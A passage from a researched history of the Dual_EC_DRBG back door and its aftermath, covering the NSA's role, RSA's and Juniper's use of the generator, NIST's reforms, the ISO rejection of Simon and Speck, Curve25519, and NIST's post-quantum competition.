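Johnson added that Q could be generated in the same way as a standard base point, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey forwarded the reply to a colleague and did not pursue it. He wrote in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then."

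Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for silencing Johnson. One possible reason is habit, since the NSA had also insisted on secrecy about the DES tables, which turned out to be sound. But that secrecy hid a method of attack the agency wanted to keep to itself. Deriving Q from a published seed would not have exposed one, and the NSA had supplied seeds for its elliptic curves only a few years earlier. Johnson's email is a second-hand account, and the NSA has never publicly explained the instruction he described.

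### The NSA's reasons and NIST's question

Niels Ferguson told the X9 group about the back door in 2005, two years before he and Shumow described it publicly. According to Kelsey's 2014 account, which Bernstein and colleagues quote, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It also wanted existing devices using these points to pass FIPS validation, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own.

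Secure generation did not address the worry that the NSA had kept the private key. The need to validate existing devices was a better argument, but it only justified allowing the old Q. NIST could have recommended a new Q to everyone else and still let the NSA validate its equipment.

The standard let users choose their own points but barred those points from FIPS validation, so the option was of little use. This may have been an oversight, since the rule was already in X9's June 2004 draft and the editors left it unchanged when they added instructions for generating new points.

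In slides from 2013, Kelsey summarised the committee's reaction to the back door as "Didn't seem like a real threat" and mentioned that at least one vendor had already built the generator with the original points. NIST told Felten's panel that it had made no further changes because the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and a back door seemed unlikely. NIST said it had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

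To answer the question it chose, NIST had to judge whether the NSA was honest. Its staff were writing the standard with NSA employees and depended on them for advice about elliptic curves, so they had good reason to give the agency the benefit of the doubt. Ferguson had already answered the other question, which was mathematical.

Leaving the generator out would also have done most users no harm, because SP 800-90 offered three faster ones. NIST had contributed two of these and concentrated on them because its staff understood that kind of generator. The NSA had supplied the third, Hash_DRBG, which NIST modified extensively and which has not attracted similar suspicion. In his 2015 explanation, Kelsey also said that Dual_EC_DRBG had a champion on the X9 editing committee, and that the committee ignored or played down outside criticism.

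### Certicom's patent application

Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, who also took part in the X9 discussions, already knew about the back door when Ferguson raised it. They worked for Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic curves. In January 2005 Certicom filed a provisional US patent application that described the back door.

In the application, Brown and Vanstone proposed two opposite uses for this discovery. One was key escrow, as in the Clipper chip, with a trusted party holding the secret number for the police. They observed that TLS exposes random values suitable for this. The other was to prevent anyone from knowing the secret number by deriving Q from the hash of an arbitrary string. This was essentially the idea that the NSA had told Johnson not to discuss.

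The US Patent Office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, which can recommend keeping them secret. It referred Certicom's application to the Defense Department in March or April 2005 (the records disagree), and the department recommended against secrecy in February 2006. The NSA gave the same advice on a later version in April 2007. The World Intellectual Property Organization published the full application online on 27 July 2006, a month after NIST approved the generator.

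Hardly anyone noticed until December 2013. Brown then wrote that he had tried to make the possibility public, "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a research paper. He had expected publicity to make X9 and NIST withdraw the default points. But Certicom apparently never told ANSI what its employees had found.

Bernstein and colleagues conclude from the referral that the NSA knew about the back door by April 2005, 14 months before NIST approved the standard. The officials who reviewed the patent may not have worked on the generator, but the officials working on it learned of the problem from Ferguson that same year. The NSA therefore can't plausibly say that it let NIST approve the points without realising the danger. However, the government could have suppressed a clear description of the back door and did not, which counts slightly against a carefully managed plot, although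 a secrecy order would have told Certicom that it had found something important.

### RSA Security's default

By August 2013 NIST had validated 401 products and software modules that used the algorithms in SP 800-90. GCN (2013) counted 66 that included Dual_EC_DRBG. Only six of those offered no alternative, so many customers may never have turned it on. These counts understate the importance of RSA Security's BSAFE library, which used Dual_EC_DRBG unless the programmer chose another generator.

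In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. Two sources familiar with the contract told Menn that the money was for making the generator BSAFE's preferred or default method. Menn compared the payment with RSA's accounts and found that it was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year (quoted in Gruber, 2013).

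In a statement reprinted by the technology policy blog Princeton CITP, RSA "categorically" denied signing a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into BSAFE. It also said that it had never made any contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products". In February 2014 its executive chairman, Art Coviello, told a security conference that RSA had worked with the NSA but that this had been public knowledge for nearly a decade, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). In these replies, RSA denied knowing of a flaw or intending to cause one, but it did not deny taking money to make the generator the default.

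The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, allows that RSA may have chosen Dual_EC_DRBG in good faith, since it was a NIST standard. It is harder to believe that RSA acted in good faith after 2007. By then Shumow and Ferguson had described the back door and Schneier had advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances, but RSA kept it as the default until NIST advised against it in September 2013.

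BSAFE also supported an optional change to TLS called Extended Random, which made each side of a connection send more random data unencrypted. Margaret Salter of the NSA and Eric Rescorla, a consultant, proposed it in 2008 with funding from the Defense Department. With the extra data, an attacker who held d needed about 2¹⁵ guesses instead of 2³¹ when the generator used P-256. Attacks also became possible on the larger curves, where the 28 random bytes that TLS normally reveals were far too few.

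The Defense Department's stated reason for Extended Random was "cryptographic parity", which the proposal did not define. Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that the extra data would have prevented. Three similar proposals appeared between 2006 and 2010, and Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied the seeds for NIST's curves, co-wrote the one from 2009. None became a standard. A 2012 study of TLS traffic found that only about one connection in 77,000 included a request for Extended Random.

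### Juniper's replaced constant

Juniper Networks added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS in October 2008. ScreenOS ran the company's NetScreen devices, which the federal government and many companies used for virtual private networks (encrypted links between sites). Juniper generated its own Q and meant to feed Dual_EC_DRBG's output into an older generator, X9.31. An eavesdropper would then have seen only X9.31's output, which would have made the back door useless.

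In fact X9.31 never ran on a device with the default settings. The routine that called Dual_EC_DRBG and the loop that called X9.31 shared a counter. The routine set the counter to 32, and the loop ran only while the counter was 31 or less, so the device skipped X9.31 and used the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG. Willem Pinckaers first pointed this out in public, on Twitter, after several experienced researchers had missed it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues took apart dozens of versions of the software and analysed the whole system in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). They retold the story in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018).

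The same release lengthened a random number that each device sends when it sets up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. With 20 bytes, an attacker would have had to guess the other 12 bytes of an x-coordinate, or 2⁹⁶ possibilities. The longer number contained a complete 30-byte block, which left only 2 bytes to guess, or 2¹⁶ possibilities. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from using more than 20 bytes. They bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted connections in all three configurations they tried.

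In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q, changing only the x-coordinate and the expected answer for one of the software's self-tests. Outsiders could not detect the change, because the output looks random to anyone who does not know d. Whoever knew the d for the new point could now read customers' traffic.

Juniper did not notice the change for three years. In October 2013, after the Snowden leaks, it assured customers that ScreenOS was safe because the software used Juniper's own points and passed the output through X9.31. By then its devices were shipping with the intruder's point, and X9.31 had not run properly since 2008. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Its first repair put the old Q back, and it did not promise to remove Dual_EC_DRBG until the press had covered the researchers' findings.

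The researchers could not tell who the intruder was or whether anyone had known the d for Juniper's original Q. Juniper refused to explain how it had generated that Q or why it had chosen Dual_EC_DRBG. In September 2021 Bloomberg News, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had replaced Q. It also reported that Juniper had adopted Dual_EC_DRBG because the Defense Department, a major customer, insisted on it.

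NSA officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", to describe a weakness that only their agency can exploit. Juniper had already built a system whose security depended on one constant, so the intruder only had to change that constant, without stealing or calculating anyone's secret number.

### What the leaked documents showed

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* reported on documents from Snowden about an NSA programme called the SIGINT Enabling Project. Two of its aims were to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence "policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". These passages show that the NSA had a policy of weakening commercial cryptography, but they do not mention Dual_EC_DRBG.

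The *Times* provided the link to the generator. It reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered a fatal weakness in a standard NIST adopted in 2006, a weakness two Microsoft cryptographers exposed in 2007. The article did not name the algorithm, but the description fitted only Dual_EC_DRBG, and the *Times* identified it several days later. The *Times* also reported that the NSA had pushed the standard on ISO and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse".

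The *Times* made at least one mistake, reporting that ISO adopted the generator after NIST did. Its most important claim depends on the reporters' interpretation of memos, and they qualified that interpretation with the word "appear". The published accounts of the leak did not include d or explain how the NSA had produced Q.

### The evidence of intent

Richard George, a cryptographer at the NSA for 41 years, has given the fullest defence. He told Physics World (*Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography 'back door', say scientists*) that the agency had never tried to put a back door in a NIST algorithm. He said P and Q came from the same system that makes cryptographic keys for the US government, and that nobody at the agency knew how they were related. But George was repeating what colleagues had told him. His account is also consistent with Johnson's email, which described Q as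 the public half of an ordinary key pair, but the NSA has offered no evidence that it destroyed the private half.

George also said in 2014 that he wanted the generator in the standard only so that the NSA could use it, and that he had assured the standards writers that nobody else would, because it was ugly and slow. That is hard to reconcile with Menn's report that the agency paid RSA $10 million to make the generator the default for other people.

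The NSA's own use of the generator is weaker evidence against a back door than it seems. If the agency believed that only it held d, it could use the algorithm in its own equipment without fear, and that use would give it a respectable reason to ask NIST for approval.

Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, and the evidence supports him. The agency had a programme for weakening standards, rejected an easy way to prove that Q was safe, and opposed a repair that would have closed the back door. It then reportedly paid to spread the generator. Each of these facts might have an innocent explanation, but it would be a strange coincidence if all of them did. There is no direct proof, such as the number d or a published NSA document describing how the agency made Q.

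The record is also incomplete. NIST told the panel that it had not carried out a formal investigation, and the NSA had not yet reviewed some of its correspondence with NIST when Felten wrote. No one from the NSA attended the panel's main meeting.

Donna Dodson, NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser, told Physics World that NIST "did not know that there was a back door" before September 2013 and "still doesn't know". Felten accepted that NIST had acted in good faith. But NIST had known since 2005 that the NSA could have a back door, and approved the points anyway. In November 2007 it wrote to Schneier that it would keep the algorithm because it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers, although Q would look the same whether or not anyone had them.

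## After 2013: NIST's reforms and the trust of other countries

By 10 September 2013, five days after newspapers described the NSA's programme for weakening commercial encryption, NIST had advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and had reopened the standard for public comment. In April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft revision of the standard. It told users to switch to one of the other three generators as quickly as possible, and listed the certified products that contained Dual_EC_DRBG.

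In 2013, NIST had no more direct evidence of a secret number than it had in 2007, when it refused to withdraw the generator. But by then the public knew that the NSA had a policy of influencing standards. Withdrawing one generator was easy compared with convincing users that NIST's other standards were sound and that the NSA could not do the same thing again.

### Seven outside reviewers

NIST's staff and leadership began discussing the affair internally in November 2013, according to *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* (Romine, 2014). In February 2014 NIST published a first draft of NISTIR 7977, which describes how it develops cryptographic standards. In April NIST's director asked an advisory committee to bring in outside experts, and in July NIST published the experts' reports and the committee's recommendations.

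The seven reviewers included Felten, Ronald Rivest (a co-inventor of RSA), the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, and Ellen Richey, the chief legal officer of Visa. The law on federal advisory committees barred them from writing a joint report, so each wrote separately. They had about six weeks and relied mainly on NIST's summaries and presentations; they did not have the original emails. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he could not tell from this material whether it had also helped to plant the back door or given in to pressure.

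Felten's main criticism was that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA" when it should have used its own judgement. He thought accepting the NSA's points would have been a mistake even if the agency had been completely honest, because the mere possibility of a back door would put people off the standard. He blamed the deference partly on NIST's small, overworked staff.

Preneel was more worried about the NSA's motives. He wrote that the agency seemed prepared to weaken US government standards to help its spying, and that ideally NIST should no longer have to coordinate with it. He told Physics World that NIST had "lost its credibility" and would need several years to regain trust.

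Rivest wanted all communication between NIST and the NSA about standards to be in writing and on the public record. He also proposed that NIST ask the NSA whether it knew of anything that would make an existing standard unacceptable. If the NSA refused to answer, he wanted NIST to plan to replace every standard that had significant NSA input, unless cryptographers had an acceptable proof that the standard was secure.

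The reviewers disagreed about what NIST should do when it could not settle a dispute with the NSA. Lipner thought NIST should take the dispute to the White House. Richey advised against appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's mission. The 1989 memorandum supports her caution, since NIST had little hope of winning under its appeals procedure.

The advisory committee settled on a milder position. NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and, when necessary, reject it.

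### What NIST changed

NIST (2015) replied to each recommendation in February 2015 and issued the final version of NISTIR 7977 in March 2016. The table compares the reviewers' main proposals with NIST's response.

| Proposal | Who made it | NIST's response |
|---|---|---|
| Put all contact with the NSA about standards in writing and on the public record | Rivest | Accepts contributions to proposed standards only in writing, and publishes comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbids it |
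| Disclose what an organisation with a conflict of interest has contributed | Richey | Names the NSA as designer when it helps to develop a standard, but not always the staff involved |
| Hold more open competitions | Preneel and Lipner | Intends to hold them where experts have not yet agreed on an approach |
| Build a team of about 40 cryptographers | Rivest | Had more than 12 by 2019, up from four when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG |
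| Review the memorandum with the NSA | Felten and Preneel | Promised a revised version in 2015 |
| Generate new elliptic curves in public | Felten | Asked for comments and planned a workshop |
| Reconsider two NSA-designed methods for encrypting keys | Felten | Kept both |
| Ask the NSA about weaknesses in all existing standards | Rivest | Did not address this in its 2015 reply |
| Set up a permanent scientific advisory board | Preneel | Did not address this in its 2015 reply |

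Under the new disclosure rules, NIST would have had to name the NSA as the designer of Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers could also have read and answered any argument the NSA made against fixing the bias in a published draft.

NIST also became less dependent on the NSA's expertise. It put an additional $6 million into its cryptographic work in 2015. Kostyuk and Landau report that it hosts five or six guest researchers in cryptography a year, some sponsored by foreign governments. NIST has twelve or so cryptographers, far fewer than Rivest wanted, but enough to run a competition in which outsiders do most of the analysis.

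Felten had singled out the two key-encryption methods because the NSA designed them and they lacked a detailed public security analysis. NIST kept them, replying that nobody had found a practical attack and that its guideline already limited message length to prevent a theoretical one. It also knew of no attack on its elliptic curves. The 2026 discovery of how the NSA had made the curves' seeds suggests that NIST was right not to abandon the curves on suspicion alone, although NIST could not have shown this in 2015.

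The most important gap concerns the period before NIST publishes a draft. In 2010 NIST and the NSA replaced their 1989 memorandum with a new one. As Felten noted, work on a standard no longer had to stop until the agencies resolved their disagreement. But the new memorandum kept the joint working group and required the group to review all security techniques "prior to public disclosure" to check that they were consistent with national security.

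The NSA can therefore still comment on a technique before the public sees a draft. NIST's promise to publish comments on drafts does not clearly cover these earlier discussions. Outsiders can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, but both agencies normally review documents about their joint work and can redact them. NIST promised a revised memorandum in 2015, but Kostyuk and Landau, writing in 2022, discuss no version later than the 2010 one.

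NISTIR 7977 also relies more on openness than on technical rules. Felten wanted standards that resist back doors by design, and Lipner wanted NIST to refuse any constant whose origin it could not explain. Either rule would have excluded Dual_EC_DRBG as NIST published it, regardless of whether anyone trusted the NSA. In its 2015 reply, NIST promised to publish security analyses and to ask designers for proofs, but it did not commit to either rule.

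### Simon and Speck

Meanwhile, the NSA had designed two new families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for cheap devices with little computing power, and published them in 2013. In 2014 the US delegation proposed them to ISO, the international standards body that had adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005. Other countries then had to decide whether to accept another NSA design.

Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, list ten combinations of block and key size, from 32-bit blocks with a 64-bit key to 128-bit blocks with a 256-bit key. The ciphers are unusually simple. Speck splits a block into two halves, x and y, and repeats one short calculation, with a new piece of key material k each time:

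new x = ((x rotated right by 8 bits) + y) ⊕ k

new y = (y rotated left by 3 bits) ⊕ new x

Rotating a number shifts its bits along and moves those that fall off one end to the other. The designers had to choose the two rotation amounts (the smallest version uses different ones) and the number of rounds. With too few rounds, an attacker can follow patterns through the whole cipher, so designers normally explain how many rounds the best attacks can break and how many they added as a safety margin.

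The NSA did not publish such an explanation with the ciphers. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a commentary from the Berlin business school ESMT, notes that cryptographers expect one from any designer. Speck has no large unexplained constant that could conceal a secret number, as the point Q in Dual_EC_DRBG could. The delegates instead feared that the NSA knew a better way to attack the ciphers than anyone else, as it had known more than outsiders about attacks on DES in the 1970s.

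iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters investigation from September 2017, describes the argument from interviews with a dozen current and former delegates and from their emails. Some of the strongest objections came from Germany, Japan and Israel, all close US partners. Opponents complained that the designers had published no peer-reviewed analysis, that industry had not adopted the ciphers, and that academics had partly succeeded in finding weaknesses. They also doubted that anyone needed the ciphers, and ISO had in fact already standardised two others for small devices, PRESENT and CLEFIA, in 2012.

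Many delegates also distrusted the NSA. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, cited the Snowden documents and said, "I don't trust the designers." After a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, the German delegate Christian Wenzel-Benner wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were "very concerned". He asked how ISO could expect companies and citizens to trust algorithms from a source that had compromised an ISO standard a few years earlier.

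Witnesses said that NSA officials at Jaipur questioned their critics' expertise. The agency told Reuters that it had designed the ciphers to protect sensitive US government equipment and that it wanted companies selling to the government to use them, which would be more likely if ISO approved them. Asked whether it could break them, the agency replied, "We firmly believe they are secure." Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive arm, said that his unit had not developed them and that there were "probably some legitimate questions" about whether anybody needed them.

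The Americans nearly got the ciphers approved. At a meeting in Abu Dhabi in October 2016, most individual delegates approved them, but the vote by countries that followed fell one vote short of the necessary two-thirds. In March 2017, in Hamilton, New Zealand, the US delegation finally distributed a 22-page account of the design and of attempts to break it. It also dropped the lightest versions of the ciphers.

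That was a real concession, because some small versions are weak even if the NSA has no secret attack. With 32-bit blocks, encrypted blocks start to repeat by chance after about

2¹⁶ = 65,536 blocks,

or 256 kilobytes of data, and in several common ways of using a cipher each repetition reveals something about the messages. With 128-bit blocks this takes about 2⁶⁴ blocks, or some 300 million terabytes. The smallest version's 64-bit key was also only as long as the one IBM had wanted for DES four decades earlier.

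The strongest versions of Simon and Speck passed another ballot of countries in August 2017, again by a single vote, with Germany, Japan and Israel still opposed. But ISO rejected the ciphers in April 2018. In their slides from that spring, *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, Ashur and Luykx (2018) complained that the NSA had "constantly and systematically" refused to explain its choices and that its 2017 paper left many questions open. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, told Tech Monitor that the agency had analysed the ciphers for several years and that academics around the world had studied them since 2014.

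No one has shown that the ciphers contain a back door, and Schneier doubted that they did in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018). Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, had supported them because nobody had broken them, though he also told Reuters that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". It was still reasonable for the delegates to demand a design rationale, as it would have been with any designer. The NSA took about two and a half years to provide one.

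The rejection also affected software outside ISO. Google engineers wanted to use Speck to encrypt cheap Android phones that were too slow for AES. Donenfeld (2018) asked them not to in *crypto: Speck support*, a message to a Linux developers' mailing list, because ISO had just rejected it. Eric Biggers of Google answered that the reasons seemed "very political" and that the alternative for these phones was no encryption at all. Google later designed a different method, Adiantum, and Linux removed Speck.

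The NSA did get part of what it wanted. According to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, the small chips that shops and warehouses use to track goods. A different committee produced these standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed the one for Simon in April 2024, according to its catalogue.

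So distrust of the NSA was strong enough to block a general standard but not universal, since more than half the countries had been willing to approve the ciphers in 2016 and 2017. The dispute is only indirect evidence about trust in NIST, which had not standardized either cipher. NIST instead held an open competition for lightweight ciphers and in 2023 chose Ascon, designed by a group of mainly Austrian researchers.

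### Curve25519

The change in the use of elliptic curves is a more direct measure of trust in NIST's standards. Bernstein had proposed Curve25519 in 2005 and published fast, working software for it. After the Snowden leaks, several standards groups considered replacing the NIST curves, and Microsoft researchers developed a method for generating new curves with almost no choices left to the designer.

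In 2015 the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises the engineers who write internet protocols, invited proposals for a curve. Google's own cryptographers chose Curve25519 without first consulting the group or NIST. Microsoft's proposal had undergone rigorous analysis, but Kostyuk and Landau report that some members of the community distrusted Microsoft because of its past behaviour in internet standards. Microsoft's own product teams eventually followed Google. The research group published a specification of Curve25519 in January 2016.

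Kostyuk and Landau present Curve25519's success as a consequence of the back door, saying that users had to replace the compromised curve. That is a mistake, because removing a random-number generator did not require anyone to change the curve they used to exchange keys. Suspicion of the NIST curves did encourage people to look for alternatives, but Google also did not want to wait for a slow standards process, and programmers liked having working code. It is impossible to say how much of Curve25519's success came from distrust.

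In 2023, NIST added signatures based on Curve25519 to its Digital Signature Standard. Adopting a curve designed by a fierce critic of the agency was a sensible response, but NIST was following industry.

### Why no one replaced NIST

Kostyuk and Landau interviewed NIST staff, academics, company engineers and European officials to find out why NIST had kept its role. They concluded that no other organisation could do the job. A replacement would need the money and staff to run a years-long competition, a reputation for neutrality, and a large group of customers who had to use the result. NIST has all of these, and federal purchasing supplies the customers.

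Europe came closest to developing an alternative to NIST's standards. After the leaks, the European Union began to talk of "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, and it had plenty of expertise. But European governments tend to treat cryptography as a matter of national security, which the EU's treaties leave to each member state. Several senior European cryptographers told Kostyuk and Landau that Germany, France and, before it left the EU, Britain had opposed a common European effort.

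The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could not overcome this resistance. It was first based on Crete, which made it harder to reach and suggested that member states did not consider it very important. One researcher said that it had spent those years "fighting for its existence". It moved a third of its staff to Athens in 2013 and later gained more resources, but it was still far less able than NIST to run a competition.

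Japan has had its own programme for evaluating ciphers since 2000, but few companies outside Japan use its recommendations. China and Russia have excellent cryptographers, but their governments conduct surveillance with few legal limits, and other countries don't trust their standards. Kuznyechik, a cipher designed by Russia's Federal Security Service, dropped out of consideration at ISO.

Companies can spread a technology quickly, as Google did, but their competitors may suspect them of favouring their own interests. The internet's volunteer engineers are better at adapting ciphers that cryptographers have already tested than at organising years of analysis. Kenny Paterson, who had co-chaired the Crypto Forum Research Group, said the group could not run anything as complex as NIST's competition for post-quantum cryptography.

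### Trust, or the lack of an alternative

Kostyuk and Landau also argue that NIST won back cryptographers' trust, and that by 2015 the two sides had returned to a "comfortable and mutually beneficial" relationship. Their best evidence comes from Preneel, who said in 2014 that NIST had lost its credibility but told them five years later that it was "doing a good job" in a difficult situation. His change of mind counts for more than the support of Lipner, who had advised the government on computer security for years and described Dual_EC_DRBG as something "that happened" to NIST.

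Other evidence for regained trust is more ambiguous. Cryptographers from 25 countries submitted designs when NIST began its post-quantum competition, but a designer does not have to trust NIST to take part. An anonymous senior cryptographer from Asia gave Kostyuk and Landau two reasons for participating: researchers from around the world check the designs, and the designs NIST chooses are "used all over the world". The first is a reason to trust the other researchers, and the second concerns NIST's influence. Kostyuk and Landau acknowledge that some attendees of NIST's first post-quantum workshop did not consider NIST trustworthy.

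Bernstein was not persuaded by the reforms. He thought NIST issued standards too quickly for outsiders to examine them properly, and he suspected that it still had a private channel to the NSA. Kostyuk and Landau call him "largely an outlier". But the 2010 memorandum gives his suspicion some basis, because it provides for private consultation between the two agencies before publication, though this does not show that the NSA has misused the arrangement.

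People's behaviour when they had a choice suggests that trust recovered only in part. ISO's members rejected Simon and Speck, which they didn't need, and Google used Curve25519 without waiting for NIST. Nearly everyone did work with NIST on a large new family of standards, for which there was no alternative. This carried little risk because the competitions were public, and hundreds of specialists with a professional interest in finding fault would have been looking for any weak design or unexplained change.

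Such dependence lasts only as long as there is no good alternative, which is why Kostyuk and Landau worried about geopolitics. They thought President Trump had made allies warier of American promises in his first term by withdrawing from international agreements, imposing tariffs on European metals and threatening to leave NATO. They still thought Europe was unlikely to abandon NIST's encryption standards, because European businesses benefit from them and a replacement would be hard to build.

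China was the greater concern. It had started its own post-quantum competition and was promoting a redesign of the internet that would give governments more control over who connects and how. Kostyuk and Landau pointed out that China can spread its cryptography without ISO's approval by building it into the networks and equipment it supplies to other countries through its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, much as American purchasing once spread DES.

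## Post-quantum standards, 2016 to 2026

NIST's competition for post-quantum cryptography was the main test of its reformed process. The winning methods will replace the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic, so a back door in one of them would be far more useful than the one in Dual_EC_DRBG.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly work out the private keys used in RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built such a machine, but an intelligence agency can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if one is built. The NSA announced in August 2015 that it planned to move to quantum-resistant methods, and NIST issued its formal call for designs in December 2016.

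### The competition

NIST accepted 69 submissions as complete and cut the field to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, explaining its choices in a public report each time. In July 2022 it selected four. Three of them became standards in August 2024: ML-KEM (originally called Kyber), which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the signature schemes ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

As in the AES competition, outside researchers eliminated some of the strongest-looking candidates. In February 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM broke the smallest version of the finalist Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core, weeks after NIST had kept it as a possible future standard. Both schemes had been in the competition since 2017.

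ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of solving equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose that the receiver's secret numbers are s₁ = 7 and s₂ = 12, and that all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 97. The receiver publishes

15s₁ + 40s₂ ≈ 4

62s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 59.

The exact right-hand sides would be 3 and 57. With two unknowns anyone could find the secret by trial, but with hundreds of unknowns the small errors defeat ordinary algebra. To send a single bit, the sender adds the equations together, which gives 77s₁ + 49s₂ ≈ 63. For a 0 she sends this as it stands. For a 1 she adds 48, about half of 97, so the right-hand side becomes 111, or 14. The receiver knows that 77 × 7 + 49 × 12 leaves remainder 60, and subtracts:

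14 − 60 = −46, which is the same as 51.

This is much closer to 48 than to 0, so the bit is 1. ML-KEM uses 3,329 in place of 97 and has 512, 768 or 1,024 secret numbers, depending on the version. Its equations have extra structure that makes them quicker to store and multiply. Mathematicians call the underlying objects lattices.

A designer who chose the multipliers (15, 40, 62 and 9 in the example) once for everybody, as the NSA chose P and Q, could hide a trap in them. ML-KEM avoids this by deriving new multipliers for every key from a random seed and a hash function. Its few fixed numbers, such as 3,329, have published reasons and leave little room for a hidden trap.

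### What the NSA did

The NSA did not submit a design. The designers named on the Kyber submission worked mainly at European universities and companies. In 2020 the NSA said publicly that it expected to adopt lattice-based methods for national security systems. Rob Joyce, then the agency's cybersecurity director, told Bloomberg in May 2022 that NSA mathematicians had tried to break the candidates and that there were no back doors.

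In its public reports, NIST justifies its selections by citing published research and says little about what the NSA told it. NIST promised to publish comments on drafts, but it chose Kyber more than a year before it issued a draft, so any advice the NSA gave on the selection could have stayed private.

The NSA adopted two of NIST's selections for its current suite, each in its strongest version, according to *CNSA2 TLS Profile* (2024), a draft specification for using the agency's approved algorithms in web encryption. NSA (2024) requires the suite in all products that use public-standard algorithms in national security systems. This is evidence against the NSA knowing of an ordinary flaw in ML-KEM, but not against a back door that only the NSA could use. Such a back door, however, needs somewhere to hide a secret, and ML-KEM has no obvious place for one.

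### Bernstein's lawsuit

In August 2022, Daniel Bernstein announced that he was suing NIST because it had not properly answered his Freedom of Information Act requests for records of its dealings with the NSA. He had both expertise and a stake in the competition, since he had co-designed SPHINCS+, which became SLH-DSA, and NTRU Prime, which lost to Kyber.

NIST released records in batches after Bernstein sued. By his account, they include a 2016 list of the members of NIST's post-quantum team, several of whom worked for the NSA. NIST had signed public messages in that team's name without disclosing the NSA members. The list is good evidence that the NSA had regular access to the people running the competition, as one would expect from the two agencies' 2010 memorandum. It isn't evidence that the NSA changed the result, and Bernstein has published no record showing that it did.

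NIST could have avoided much of this suspicion by publishing the list in 2016. Bernstein had to sue for information that NIST should have made public under its reformed process.

### The arithmetic of Kyber-512

In October 2023 Bernstein accused NIST of miscalculating the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version. NIST required it to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which NIST put at about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. Kyber's designers had estimated that the best attack would take 2¹⁵¹ operations, but with a range from 2¹³⁵ to 2¹⁶⁵. Improved attacks then brought the central estimate below the target.

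NIST replied that these estimates left out the cost of memory. The attacks search through enormous tables, and fetching data from a huge memory takes far more effort than a simple calculation. Bernstein agreed that memory is expensive but said that NIST had multiplied two costs it should have added. With invented round numbers, suppose that an attack has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and that each step needs 2²⁵ operations' worth of calculation and 2³⁵ operations' worth of memory access. The total is

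2¹⁰⁰ × (2²⁵ + 2³⁵) ≈ 2¹³⁵.

Multiplying all three numbers gives 2¹⁶⁰ instead, which overstates the attacker's work more than thirty million times.

Dustin Moody, who leads the project at NIST, told *New Scientist* that NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis and that intelligent people could hold different views where there is no scientific certainty. That is a fair comment on the difficulty of attacks that nobody can run, but it doesn't answer Bernstein's objection about adding and multiplying, which was right. Whether Kyber-512 misses the target depends on how much memory use adds to the difficulty of an attack, which researchers have not settled.

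The practical stakes were small. Even the lower estimates of the computation needed for an attack are far beyond anyone's capacity, and although NIST kept the smallest version, it recommends ML-KEM-768 as the default. That was a poor result for the NSA if it wanted the world to use a weak version. Bernstein could also argue from public documents, which Hellman and Diffie could not do with the DES tables in 1976.

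### Alone or combined

A related argument broke out at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes internet protocols, including TLS. A browser can agree on keys using ML-KEM alone, or it can use a hybrid, which mixes the results of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange into one key. To recover a hybrid key, an attacker has to break both ML-KEM and the elliptic-curve exchange.

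The main argument for hybrids is that new cryptography sometimes fails. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE combined with Curve25519 on real web traffic. When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE three years later, Curve25519 still protected any recorded connections from that attack. Curve25519 also takes little computing time and adds only 32 bytes to an ML-KEM-768 public key of 1,184 bytes.

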